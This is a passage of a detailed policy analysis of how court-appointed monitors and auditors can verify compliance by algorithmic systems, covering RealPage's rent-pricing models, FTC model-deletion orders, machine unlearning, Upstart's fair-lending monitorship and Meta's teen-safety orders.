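For the runtime ban, the monitor can start with the code, which should show which databases the pricing program reads. The monitor can compare it with the access logs, since a live program may not match the code that a company hands over. A test can then confirm the result. The monitor asks for a price for one building, raises a competitor's confidential rents from $2,000 to $2,400 in a test copy of the data, changes nothing else and asks again. If the price changes, that is strong evidence that RealPage is violating the ban. If it doesn't,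 that is weaker evidence of compliance, because the competitor's rents might matter only in other circumstances, such as when the building is nearly full.

Test prices reveal much less about training. To check that, the monitor needs the data's lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and which systems it passed through. The monitor could start by computing the hash of a model in live use, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The same hash should appear in RealPage's retraining log, next to the date, the version of the training program and the database copy used. The monitor can then check the copy's age and look for data that should not be there. Competitors' rents, for example, may appear only in the training data for the model that predicts renewals after an offer.

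A log can be wrong, so the best check is to repeat the training. The judgment's definition of training mentions random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees. An ordinary computer can usually retrain one. If the data and settings listed in the log produce a model that makes the same predictions as the live one, the log is probably accurate. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a related approach for neural networks. The developer hands over the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other without repeating the whole process.

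RealPage had 180 days to retrain its models, starting when the court entered the interim order that accompanied the November 2025 settlement. It may therefore have finished before the monitor had an approved work plan. The monitor would then have to reconstruct the retraining from whatever records RealPage kept.

The geographic limit is meant to stop a model from learning patterns specific to one city. RealPage's three existing models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Any new model trained on competitors' confidential data must not distinguish between places within the country. A monitor could test an existing model by giving it data for two identical buildings in California, one in Los Angeles and one in Fresno, with the same public rents nearby. The predictions should match. A difference would suggest that the model had learned something local, perhaps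 through a variable that nobody thinks of as geographic, such as average neighbourhood income.

The department allowed state-level variables because states tend to be larger than the largest local market in its complaint. This is generally true, but the judgment's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia. If the same definition applies here, the model may treat Washington as its own category, even though the city's rental market extends into Maryland and Virginia.

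Symmetrical price limits are the easiest to test. One limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's. If a landlord sets it at 5 per cent and yesterday's recommendation was $2,000, the software must be able to fall to $1,900 as well as rise to $2,100. The old floor and ceiling must work the same way. If the market range is $1,800 to $2,200 and the software can recommend 10 per cent above the top, or $2,420, it must also let the landlord permit 10 per cent below the bottom, or $1,620. The monitor, or any landlord who licenses the product, could simulate a surge and a slump in demand and see where the recommendations stop.

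All of this is implementation review. The settlement has no compliance metric for rents, so RealPage could satisfy every limit without rents changing. For five years after the judgment, the department itself may decide that the settlement has failed to fully redress the alleged violations, reopen the case and ask the court for further relief. This comes close to a merits review, though the department would be reviewing a settlement it negotiated.

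### What the monitor may see, and who sees the report

The judgment gives both the department and the monitor a right to inspect code, although the department mentions this right only for itself in its explanation of the settlement. The monitor may obtain the code and "pseudocode", a plain-language description of the program's steps, or inspect them at a place the department chooses. The monitor may also interview staff and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models, how the software sets prices and whether it uses confidential data.

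The list does not include running the software or retraining a model. The monitor may take any steps that it and the department consider necessary, and RealPage must give full access to its records and facilities, subject to protection for trade secrets. These terms probably cover both tasks, but a careful monitor would list both tasks in the work plan.

RealPage has little control over the monitor. It may propose three candidates, but the department can ignore them and make its own choice, subject to the court's approval. RealPage pays the monitor and any experts the monitor hires, and failing to pay promptly is a violation. It can object to the monitor's actions only on grounds of malfeasance. It must remind its employees every year that they may speak to the monitor without fear of reprisal. By contrast, Guidehouse, which Meta proposed, worked from a table that Meta supplied.

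The monitor depends on the department, which approves the work plan, settles disputes about it, can extend the monitor's term and can recommend a replacement to the court. This would matter if the department lost interest in the case, or preferred to announce that its settlement had worked. The monitor's main protection is the right to speak to the judge privately.

The annual reports go to the department, which may share them only within the executive branch, in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. The public can read Guidehouse's figures for Meta, but tenants and the states that sued alongside the department may never learn what RealPage's monitor found. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the reports may describe code and landlords' data, but the monitor could publish which limits RealPage had met without revealing either.

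The monitor serves for three years from the final work plan. The department can add up to 18 months, which can start after a gap, so it could bring the monitor back when RealPage launched a new product. The judgment lasts seven years, unless the department ends it after four. After the monitor leaves, the department relies on its own inspections and on statements that RealPage's staff make under penalty of perjury. RealPage's general counsel certifies each year that the company has complied with the data and product limits, and its advisers to landlords attest that they have not passed on competitors' data.

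### Critics, and the vendor's word

The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, called the runtime ban ambiguous in its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) and asked the department to amend its definitions. It submitted the comments during the public consultation that American law requires for such settlements. The institute also asked how the settlement would stop RealPage from developing collusive pricing rules when its models can draw on detailed, current and local public data.

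The monitor cannot resolve that question. If every landlord's software reads the same public listings and responds to them the same way, rents in a city could move together without any confidential data being shared, and the monitor would have to report full compliance.

The Justice Department received eight comments and did not change its position, according to its response in *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). It told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). RealPage complained of "misinformation" about its software, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

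RealPage argues that the federal deal leaves the states nothing to pursue, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A separate lawsuit by renters continues against RealPage, although 41 landlords and managers have settled for about $360 million, as Realtid reported in *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. If the states win, RealPage could face a second set of mandated changes, perhaps with a second monitor.

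The department has also been settling with the landlords. Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination* lists Cortland, Greystar, LivCor and Willow Bridge, and Pinnacle followed in September 2026. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle describes a cheaper kind of oversight. Pinnacle gets a monitor if the court finds that it has broken the agreement, or if it uses another company's pricing software without a certificate from the vendor. The certificate must confirm that the product does not use competitors' confidential data to set rents and that it meets the other requirements.

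A certificate costs much less than a monitor, and the vendor that provides it knows whether it is true. But the vendor also wants to sell the software, and Pinnacle probably can't check the claim. Under this settlement, the department can inspect the code of pricing software that Pinnacle owns, but not the vendor's. Relying on a certificate makes most sense when an independent monitor is already examining the vendor, yet certificates are available only for products that RealPage did not make.

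The rule for Pinnacle is stricter and simpler than the one for RealPage. As the department describes it, Pinnacle may not use outside software whose algorithm was trained on anyone else's data, however old. A single record from another landlord in the training data would show a breach, so an inspector would not have to work out when any lease ended.

### Orders to destroy a model

RealPage may keep its models if it retrains them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further in several cases and required companies to destroy models built on data they should not have had.

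Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The Commission alleged that the company misled users about face recognition, kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from customers' pictures to develop recognition technology for sale to other businesses. The Commission's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the closed accounts' photographs, the facial data it had extracted without users' express consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with users' biometric information. As proof, the Commission asked for a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

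WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case in 2022 over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's personal information without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the information and any models built from it, again with a sworn statement as proof.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and the Commission alleged that the system wrongly flagged many customers. Under a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and delete the images and any models derived from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received this material to delete it, since a model's owner may not hold the only copy.

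None of the three orders required an outsider to confirm that the models had been deleted. Rite Aid had to hire an independent assessor, but only to review its data security. The Commission had long required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme and could have required a similar review of the deletions. Instead, it relied on its power to demand further records and on the threat of prosecution for false statements. That threat gives executives a strong reason not to lie, but it does little about honest mistakes, such as forgetting a backup.

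An outside check would not have been very difficult. A monitor could list the models, record each one's hash, search the company's storage and backups for matching files, and confirm that the live service had stopped using them. Deciding what else the order covers is harder. If engineers used the old model to label data for its successor, the successor derives partly from the forbidden photographs even if it never processed one. Orders that cover models developed "in part" from the data seem to include it, but only the development records would show the connection. A search also can't rule out a copy on an undisclosed computer.

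### Removing the data but keeping the model

Destroying a model is expensive when only a small part of its training data was unlawful. Suppose a company trained a face recognition model on ten million photographs and had no right to use 50,000 of them. It could retrain the model from scratch on the other 9.95 million, as the RealPage settlement in effect requires for data that break its rules. Or it could try to remove the influence of the 50,000 from the existing model, which is called machine unlearning.

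One form of unlearning is easy to trace. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the 50,000 photographs are all in two of twenty parts, the company has to retrain only two models, and a monitor can check those two as it would any other retraining. If the photographs are scattered across all twenty, the company saves much less.

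Most other methods are quicker. They adjust the finished model directly so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. After an order to delete a model, the monitor checks whether a particular file still exists, but after unlearning it has to ask how the model would have behaved without the data. The company usually has no model trained without the data to use for comparison.

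The monitor can look for traces of the removed photographs in the model. If the model recognises people in those photographs 96 per cent of the time, but people in similar photographs that it never processed only 90 per cent of the time, some influence probably remains. If both figures are 90 per cent, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because many photographs leave no measurable trace and the model might have passed the same test before the company removed anything.

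Inspecting the finished model, however closely, cannot prove that the company left the data out. Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a given piece of data can lead to the same model, and they argue that an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced it. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* that a dishonest company can defeat even checks designed to verify that data was removed.

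A court that wants a verifiable change therefore has good reason to order deletion or full retraining, and to accept unlearning only where the cost of retraining is disproportionate to the harm. It also needs to consider timing, because the forbidden data and the old model that the company must destroy are the monitor's best evidence, and nobody can search for traces of photographs that no longer exist. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, and there was no monitor to record them first. An inventory of the files and their hashes, taken before the deletion, would have preserved some of that evidence without keeping the photographs.

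## Upstart: a monitor who could only recommend

Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess applications for personal loans, agreed to a monitor in December 2020. The agreement was a contract with the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, which both feared that Upstart's model disadvantaged Black borrowers. No court or regulator had ordered the monitoring, so the changes that followed were not mandated and no judge could punish Upstart for refusing them. The case is useful because it is complete. Between 2021 and 2024 a law firm, Relman Colfax, tested a working lending model in far more depth than Guidehouse tested Meta's ad system, and recommended changes that it had no power to impose.

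### A promise that no court could enforce

The dispute over Upstart began in February 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center published a study concluding that the company charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the study, but it did consider an applicant's college when judging creditworthiness, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reported after an inquiry by Democratic senators.

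Before the monitoring began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of these colleges earn $45,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $49,500 counts the same as another college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10 per cent above their group's average. Relman tested only the altered model, so its results cannot show whether this change narrowed any gap.

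Under the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart promised to adopt each of Relman's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, or to find another method that improved fairness by the same amount. But the parties also agreed not to go to court over a breach, except of the promise to keep drafts and full reports confidential. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two organisations could end the agreement and regain their right to sue it for discrimination. They had given up that right only for the agreement's term, so Upstart risked little by refusing near the end.

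Upstart paid Relman a fee capped at $1.75 million. The fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the firm without good cause. Relman chose its own tests after consulting both sides and had the final say over its reports, except that it could not publish Upstart's specific test results.

Upstart also had duties to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. In November 2020 the agency gave Upstart a no-action letter, an assurance about enforcement, on the condition that the company test its model for adverse impact and research fairer alternatives.

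### Measuring the gap in approvals

Relman's main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 800 of 2,000 white applicants, the rates are 30 and 40 per cent and the ratio is 75 per cent. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) treats a ratio below 90 per cent as requiring a search for a better model. In this example, the lender would have to approve 60 more Black applicants to reach the threshold.

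American employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb, 80 per cent. Relman chose the stricter figure because a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, which is harder with a hiring process. Without a threshold, a trivial loss for one group could rule out a model that brings a large gain for another. In Relman's hypothetical, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68 to 88 per cent but lowers it for women from 99 to 98.

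A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or credit history. Relman chose not to adjust for such differences, because comparing only applicants with the same credit score would hide the possibility that another scoring method predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap.

Like Meta, Upstart had to estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. Meta assigned each user to a single group, but Relman split each applicant across groups by probability, so someone with a two in three chance of being African American counted as two-thirds of an African American applicant. This method avoids treating a probable classification as certain.

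Relman worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. They had Upstart's loan data, its list of variables and its pricing software. They experimented on a replica of the model, then had promising versions retrained inside Upstart's systems to check that the results held. For some tests, they saw generic labels instead of variable names.

The main sample consisted of people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met the basic requirements of at least one of Upstart's partner banks, so any gap would generally come from Upstart's model rather than the banks' rules. Relman found that the ratio for Black applicants was below the 90 per cent threshold, while the ratio for women was above it but below 100 per cent. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these differences were too small to trigger a search. The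 published reports omit the ratios, so readers cannot tell how far below the threshold the ratio for Black applicants was.

Relman also looked for variables that served as proxies for race. It found none that was likely to do so individually, but it could not rule out proxies that the model formed by combining variables during training.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that predicts nearly as well as the existing one, with smaller gaps between groups. As Relman interpreted American lending law, a model that disproportionately affects a protected group can be unlawful if such an alternative would reasonably meet the lender's legitimate needs.

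To find alternatives, the team removed different combinations of variables, adjusted the training settings and retrained the model each time. It then measured each version's prediction error and approval gaps. The team used estimated race to compare the results, but the models did not take race as an input. The team rejected versions that created a significant new gap for another group or significantly worsened an existing one.

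Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the results, Model 2 and Model 4, both of which raised the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
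| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Every group's approval ratio at least 90%? | Not reported | Yes |

The points come from Upstart's confidential measure of error, which covers both defaults and early repayment. Relman did not publish the existing model's total, so an outsider cannot convert 4.8 points into a percentage.

Upstart earns a fee from its partners for each accepted loan, so it would gain directly from either alternative. The banks and investors that fund the loans would bear the expected loss. But the profit estimates depend on the existing model's predictions being correct. Relman doubted that they were, because in its tests the model predicted too many defaults. No one knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid, either.

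### How much accuracy to give up

Relman would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. It set a limit of 10 points of extra error, which it derived from the uncertainty in Upstart's testing.

To test a model, Upstart divides its loan records into equal parts, trains on all but one and measures the error on the part it left out. It repeats this until it has tested every part, then averages the errors. The invented results below show why the two sides could disagree about the same tests.

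| Part left out for testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of existing model | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Error of alternative | 475 | 494 | 505 | 516 | 534 | 504.8 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10 points, the same as Relman calculated for Upstart's real model. By Relman's reasoning, repeating the exercise on similar data would give an average between 490 and 510 about 68 per cent of the time. The alternative's average falls within this range. Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the existing model, so Relman thought a court could well find the alternative good enough too.

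Upstart instead subtracts one model's error from the other's on each part of the data. Here the alternative's error is higher on every part, by between 4 and 6 points. Some borrowers are harder to predict than others, which makes both models' errors rise and fall together, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. On these numbers, Upstart would be right that the existing model is more accurate. Relman answered that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter in practice.

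Relman's line is awkward because it depends on a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. Relman calculated that its range would be closer to 5 points with the 15 tests that Upstart normally runs. It considered that range probably too narrow, because the tests were not fully independent. Model 2 would still have qualified within it. But under this method, a lender that runs more tests on its model has to give up less accuracy, regardless of how much its business could tolerate losing.

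Relman's other experiments give more direct evidence of whether the difference matters. Relman trained two models on about four years of loans made before December 2018, one designed to reduce the gap for Black borrowers. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of the data. This suggests that a difference in error of several points in development can almost disappear in use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Relman used a simpler model than Upstart's and chose the variables using data that included the 2019 loans.

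In a separate test, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. Its additional error may therefore have come largely from predicting early repayment, which affects investors' returns but is weak evidence of whether a borrower can afford a loan.

Upstart argued that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, because lenders and investors could take their money elsewhere. The estimated 3.6 per cent fall in partners' profit gives this argument some support. But Relman knew of lenders that would accept a fairer model even if it worsened a common measure of accuracy by up to 5 per cent. Some reasoned that they should not reject a fairer model over a decline too small to make them rebuild an existing one.

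Nobody had the authority to decide between the two positions. Courts and regulators had set no numerical limit, and Relman accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Meta's housing settlement avoided this problem by fixing its targets in advance and leaving disputes to a judge.

### What Upstart adopted and what it refused

Upstart replaced its model before Relman had finished testing the alternatives. Recommending an improvement to the old model would have had little point, so in September 2022 Relman instead recommended that Upstart repeat the search for fairer versions whenever it updated its model, adopt any it found within the permitted range of error, and report the results to Relman.

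Upstart accepted most of this. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart improved its testing before each update, adopted the 90 per cent threshold and began checking for variables that stood in for race. It also limited how far some variables, such as the year of an applicant's most recent degree, could distinguish older borrowers from younger ones.

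Upstart refused to accept the permitted range of error. Relman recommended using Upstart's newest technique for reducing gaps when a ratio fell below 90 per cent, but Upstart, citing the cost, planned to use it mainly below 80. Upstart claimed that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but Relman did not verify this.

Upstart instead proposed a lending programme with lower interest rates for disadvantaged groups, which American law permits. Relman and the two organisations declined to endorse it or help design it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved.

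Relman wrote that Upstart had adopted "nearly all" of its recommendations. That is accurate, but the recommendations Upstart accepted were mostly about how to look for unfairness, and the one it refused would have determined whether it had to use a fairer model after finding one. An existing model is built to score well on the lender's chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse. Relman warned that if the lender rejects every such alternative, even elaborate testing "risks simply becoming window-dressing". This is only one company's response, but it is a reason not to judge a monitor by the proportion of its recommendations that are adopted. The same caution applies to Meta's 2026 settlement over teenage users, which also provides for non-binding recommendations.

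The two organisations could have sued, but they would have had to persuade a court to accept a legal standard that Relman, their own monitor, called uncertain. Relman urged regulators to issue guidance on when a lender must adopt a fairer model.

Publication let outsiders check the company's description of the findings. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) quotes an Upstart executive as saying the monitor had "confirmed our model does not lead to pricing disparities". The monitor, Relman, had found some price disparities, though all were below its threshold.

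Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart has also calculated that in 2022 its model approved 91 per cent more Black applicants than a hypothetical traditional model would have. Even if this is right, the model could still leave a gap that a slightly different model would reduce.

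In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with another lender, the student loan company Earnest, over allegations that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by considering the average default rate at their colleges. The settlement required Earnest to test its models for discrimination and report to the attorney general's office. A similar requirement would have settled the dispute at Upstart only if it also specified how much accuracy a lender must give up.

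## Meta's teenage users: one order with an auditor, one without

Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model, and no court had set a figure. In its case against Meta, New Mexico asked for a monitor who could settle such questions. The judge thought this would give the monitor too much power, and his judgment of 6 August 2026 did not include one. On 26 August, a federal court entered a settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general that provides for an independent auditor.

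The two orders require similar changes to Instagram and Facebook. In the table, details of the New Mexico judgment come from PPC Land, and details of the settlement come mainly from *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| For users under 18 | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit across both apps | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
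| Night | No push notifications from 10pm to 7am | The same by default, plus a block on use from midnight to 6am that a parent can lift |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8am to 3pm | The same by default |
| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Not shown |
| Recommendation algorithm | No change | Option of a feed that is not personalised |
| Who reports on compliance | Meta, twice a year | An independent auditor, once a year |

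### The state's case for a monitor

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The state argued that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, rather than users' posts, had exposed children to harm, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing published by the New Mexico Legislature. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance and what Meta had to do about it.

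The state's demands were ambitious. Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* lists demands that include 99 per cent accuracy in verifying that children on the platform are at least 13, recommendation algorithms that do not put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing, and independent oversight by a court-appointed monitor.

Some trial evidence helps explain why a state would not want to rely on Meta's own figures. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that Meta's published enforcement reports measure how well the company detects violations, not how much harm there is. If users posted 10,000 harmful items and Meta removed 2,000 of them, 1,900 before anyone complained, the company could truthfully report that it found 95 per cent of the removed items itself, even though 8,000 harmful items stayed up.

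Meta had more revealing numbers internally. In a 2019 test, it found that 26 per cent of the people its software recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. According to an internal chat from 2020, a feature called People You May Know was responsible for 80 per cent of prohibited connections between adults and minors. A monitor could have asked for figures like these every year.

The commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children testified about the reports of child abuse material that Meta sends to the authorities. He said officers need a warrant to open about 75 per cent of them, because no one at Meta has looked at the material first. He called most of the reports "junk tips", so their number alone is not evidence of diligence.

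Meta answered with evidence that a monitor would slow down its safety work. The extent of the delay would depend on the monitor's powers. If Meta had to wait for approval before every release, an urgent fix could be late. A monitor who tested features already in use would mainly take up the time of the engineers answering questions. Meta's lawyers also objected to the state's package as a whole. They said it might force the company to withdraw its apps from New Mexico because it could not guarantee "the perfection the State demands".

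### Who may set the standard

Judge Biedscheid took his comparison with a polluting factory from Meta's lawyers, who argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not close it or interfere with what it makes. PPC Land reports that he used the comparison to argue against the state's proposed monitor, which he said would have set the acceptable levels and also chosen which pollutants to test and compelled the owner to make a different product.

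He was equally critical of the state's proposals for the recommendation algorithms, which he called "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He compared their effect on Meta's business to putting the factory into receivership. His criticism was of the proposals themselves, but their vagueness also affects the monitor's role. If an order tells a company to make its algorithm healthier for teenagers without giving a figure, someone will have to supply one later, most likely the monitor.

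Biedscheid also concluded that changing how Meta ranks content would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A monitor with the power to set acceptable levels of harmful content might have ended up controlling that ranking, which the judge believed he could not do himself.

These are good reasons to refuse the monitor that New Mexico asked for, but weaker reasons to have no monitor at all. A monitor could have measured compliance with the changes Biedscheid ordered without having any say over what they should be. Much of that work would have been simple. The monitor could have tested whether a teenager's phone receives push notifications at 11pm, and Meta's logs should show whether any account was used for more than 90 hours in a month. Guidehouse did a similarly limited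 job for the housing ads, checking Meta's figures against targets that other people had set.

Measuring compliance overlaps with setting standards, though. Suppose a 15-year-old asks one of Meta's chatbots to help write a love scene for a school play. Before counting violations, a monitor has to decide whether the reply breaks the ban on romantic conversations, and that decision changes the result. How many conversations the monitor samples and what kinds of prompts it tries also change the result.

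A court can deal with this by having the monitor draft the definitions and test methods, letting both sides comment, and having a judge approve them before anyone knows the results. RealPage's monitor has to follow roughly this process, except that the Justice Department gives the approval. Biedscheid required Meta to get the state's approval for the information screens it will show users. He could have required the same approval for a monitor's test plan.

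### What Meta will report about itself

Meta's own status reports are due by 30 June and 31 December each year. These may be enough for the notification ban, because the state can check them with a few phones. Other parts of the order let Meta control both the result and how it is measured.

One of the few numerical targets concerns child sexual abuse material. Meta must report a baseline detection rate and improve it by at least 5 per cent by the end of the five years. If the baseline is 60 per cent, it isn't obvious whether the target is 63 per cent (5 per cent higher) or 65 per cent (five percentage points higher).

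The larger problem is that a detection rate depends on how much material goes undetected, which Meta can only estimate. Suppose it estimates that New Mexico users shared 1,000 abusive images and that it caught 600. If a new method later lowers the estimate to 900, the rate rises from 60 to 67 per cent even though Meta has caught no more images. An honest company could do this by accident. A monitor would have prevented it by insisting that Meta use the same method throughout or recalculate the baseline whenever the method changed.

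The order requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $9 million for implementation, quality improvement and evaluation. The fund is mainly for treating and preventing harm to young people, so the evaluation money appears to be meant for assessing those services rather than Meta's software.

The Associated Press article *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) notes that Meta has no deadline to introduce the safeguards, so it is uncertain when they will arrive. A few individual tasks do have dates. For example, Meta has two years to try to develop a model that predicts which users are under 13.

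Meta's planned appeal adds to the uncertainty. If the company posts a bond as security for the judgment, the five-year period stops running until the appeal is over. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, expected that to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). He planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. (The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October, reported in The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), is a different matter, about data privacy and hate speech on Facebook.)

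### The auditor that Meta accepted

The attorneys general settled eight days after their trial against Meta began. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers and others considered the auditor a key element of the deal, though nobody thought the provision perfect. Swift describes the provision as an example of enforcement terms that the states negotiated but New Mexico did not get from its judge.

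Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together. Neither California's announcement nor Minnesota's named one, and California's said Meta still had to make the appointment. The auditor works from a written work plan. The plan matters more here than in the housing case, where the formula for Variance was already settled, because the auditor has to examine several different systems, some of which have no obvious test.

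California announced that the auditor would have "expansive access to information and resources", but the auditor's requests go through one designated Meta employee. This coordinator is useful because an outsider may not know which of many teams maintains a particular model, and the coordinator can find out. But the coordinator also learns what the auditor is interested in, often before the relevant engineers do, and can delay requests without refusing any. If the auditor logged each request with the dates it was sent and answered, the auditor could show the states whether delays were becoming a pattern.

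Meta may also withhold material covered by legal privilege, such as advice from its lawyers. That protection is normal, but Meta might also claim it for the results of a test of the age model if a lawyer asked for the test and the engineers sent the results to the legal department. The auditor's best response is to run the test again and rely on the new results.

The settlement balances these restrictions by prohibiting retaliation and letting the auditor contact the states at any time. The contact is probably more valuable, because an auditor who thinks Meta is stalling can tell the states without waiting for the annual report, and the states can then put pressure on the company or go to the judge.

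### Checking a prediction of age

Almost every protection in the settlement depends on software that estimates age. If Meta's model classifies a 14-year-old as an adult, the time limit, the night block and the ban on cosmetic surgery filters do not apply to her. An auditor could find that all three work perfectly on the accounts Meta has labelled as teenagers' and still miss the main failure, which is teenagers being labelled as adults.

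New Mexico demanded 99 per cent accuracy, but a model could meet that standard without identifying any children under 13. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to children under 13, a model that classifies every user as 13 or older is right about the other 99,000, and so is 99 per cent accurate. An age standard therefore needs separate limits on how many children the model misses and how many older users it wrongly flags.

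Meeting one of these limits makes the other harder to meet. Suppose a better model finds 800 of the 1,000 children but also flags 2 per cent of the other 99,000 users. That is 1,980 people, so about seven in ten of the flagged accounts belong to someone old enough to have one. Meta could make the model more cautious so that it flags fewer of these people, but it would also find fewer children.

Meta and the states decided some of these questions in advance. Their settlement sets numerical accuracy ceilings and limits deletion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. This partly avoids Biedscheid's objection, because the auditor only has to test against numbers the parties chose.

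To do so, the auditor needs a group of users whose real ages are known. People who have shown Meta an identity document are a convenient but misleading sample, since a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 is unlikely to have shown one. The auditor could instead recruit families, confirm the children's ages with their parents and check how the model had classified the children's existing accounts. The sample would have to include children who had lied about their age, because the model is meant to find them.

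The settlement also goes further than the New Mexico judge thought he could. Biedscheid concluded that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that restricts the collection of data from under-13s, prevented him from ordering Meta to request children's personal data or track them passively, even to check their ages. In the settlement, the attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over the data that the under-13 model needs. This gave Meta some legal protection for building the model, in exchange for a commitment that a court might not have been able to impose. It also makes an independent check more important, because the states have given up one way to object if Meta mishandles the data.

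### Secondary accounts and replaced features

If a time limit applies to each account separately, a teenager can use Instagram for two hours under her own name, then switch to an account that gives her age as 24 and carry on. Meta would record one teenager stopped after 120 minutes and one adult with no limit. The settlement therefore also covers matching secondary accounts to the same user.

Matching accounts to one person is also a prediction, and it can be wrong. Two accounts used on one tablet may belong to one girl, or to a girl and her mother. The software might fail to link the girl's two accounts, which would let her get around the limit, or it might link the mother's account to her daughter's and lock the mother out at midnight. An auditor could ask the recruited families to list every account in the household, then count both kinds of mistake. Test accounts created by an auditor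 would be less useful because they lack the years of use with the same friends, phones and habits that the software probably needs to make a match.

The most informative figure for the time limit would be total minutes per teenager, not per account. The auditor could also use it to begin reviewing the measures' effects, as the states expect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) describes, for example, compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use. An auditor could confirm in an afternoon that the pauses occur, but finding out whether teenagers put the phone down afterwards would require comparing how long they used the apps with and without the pauses.

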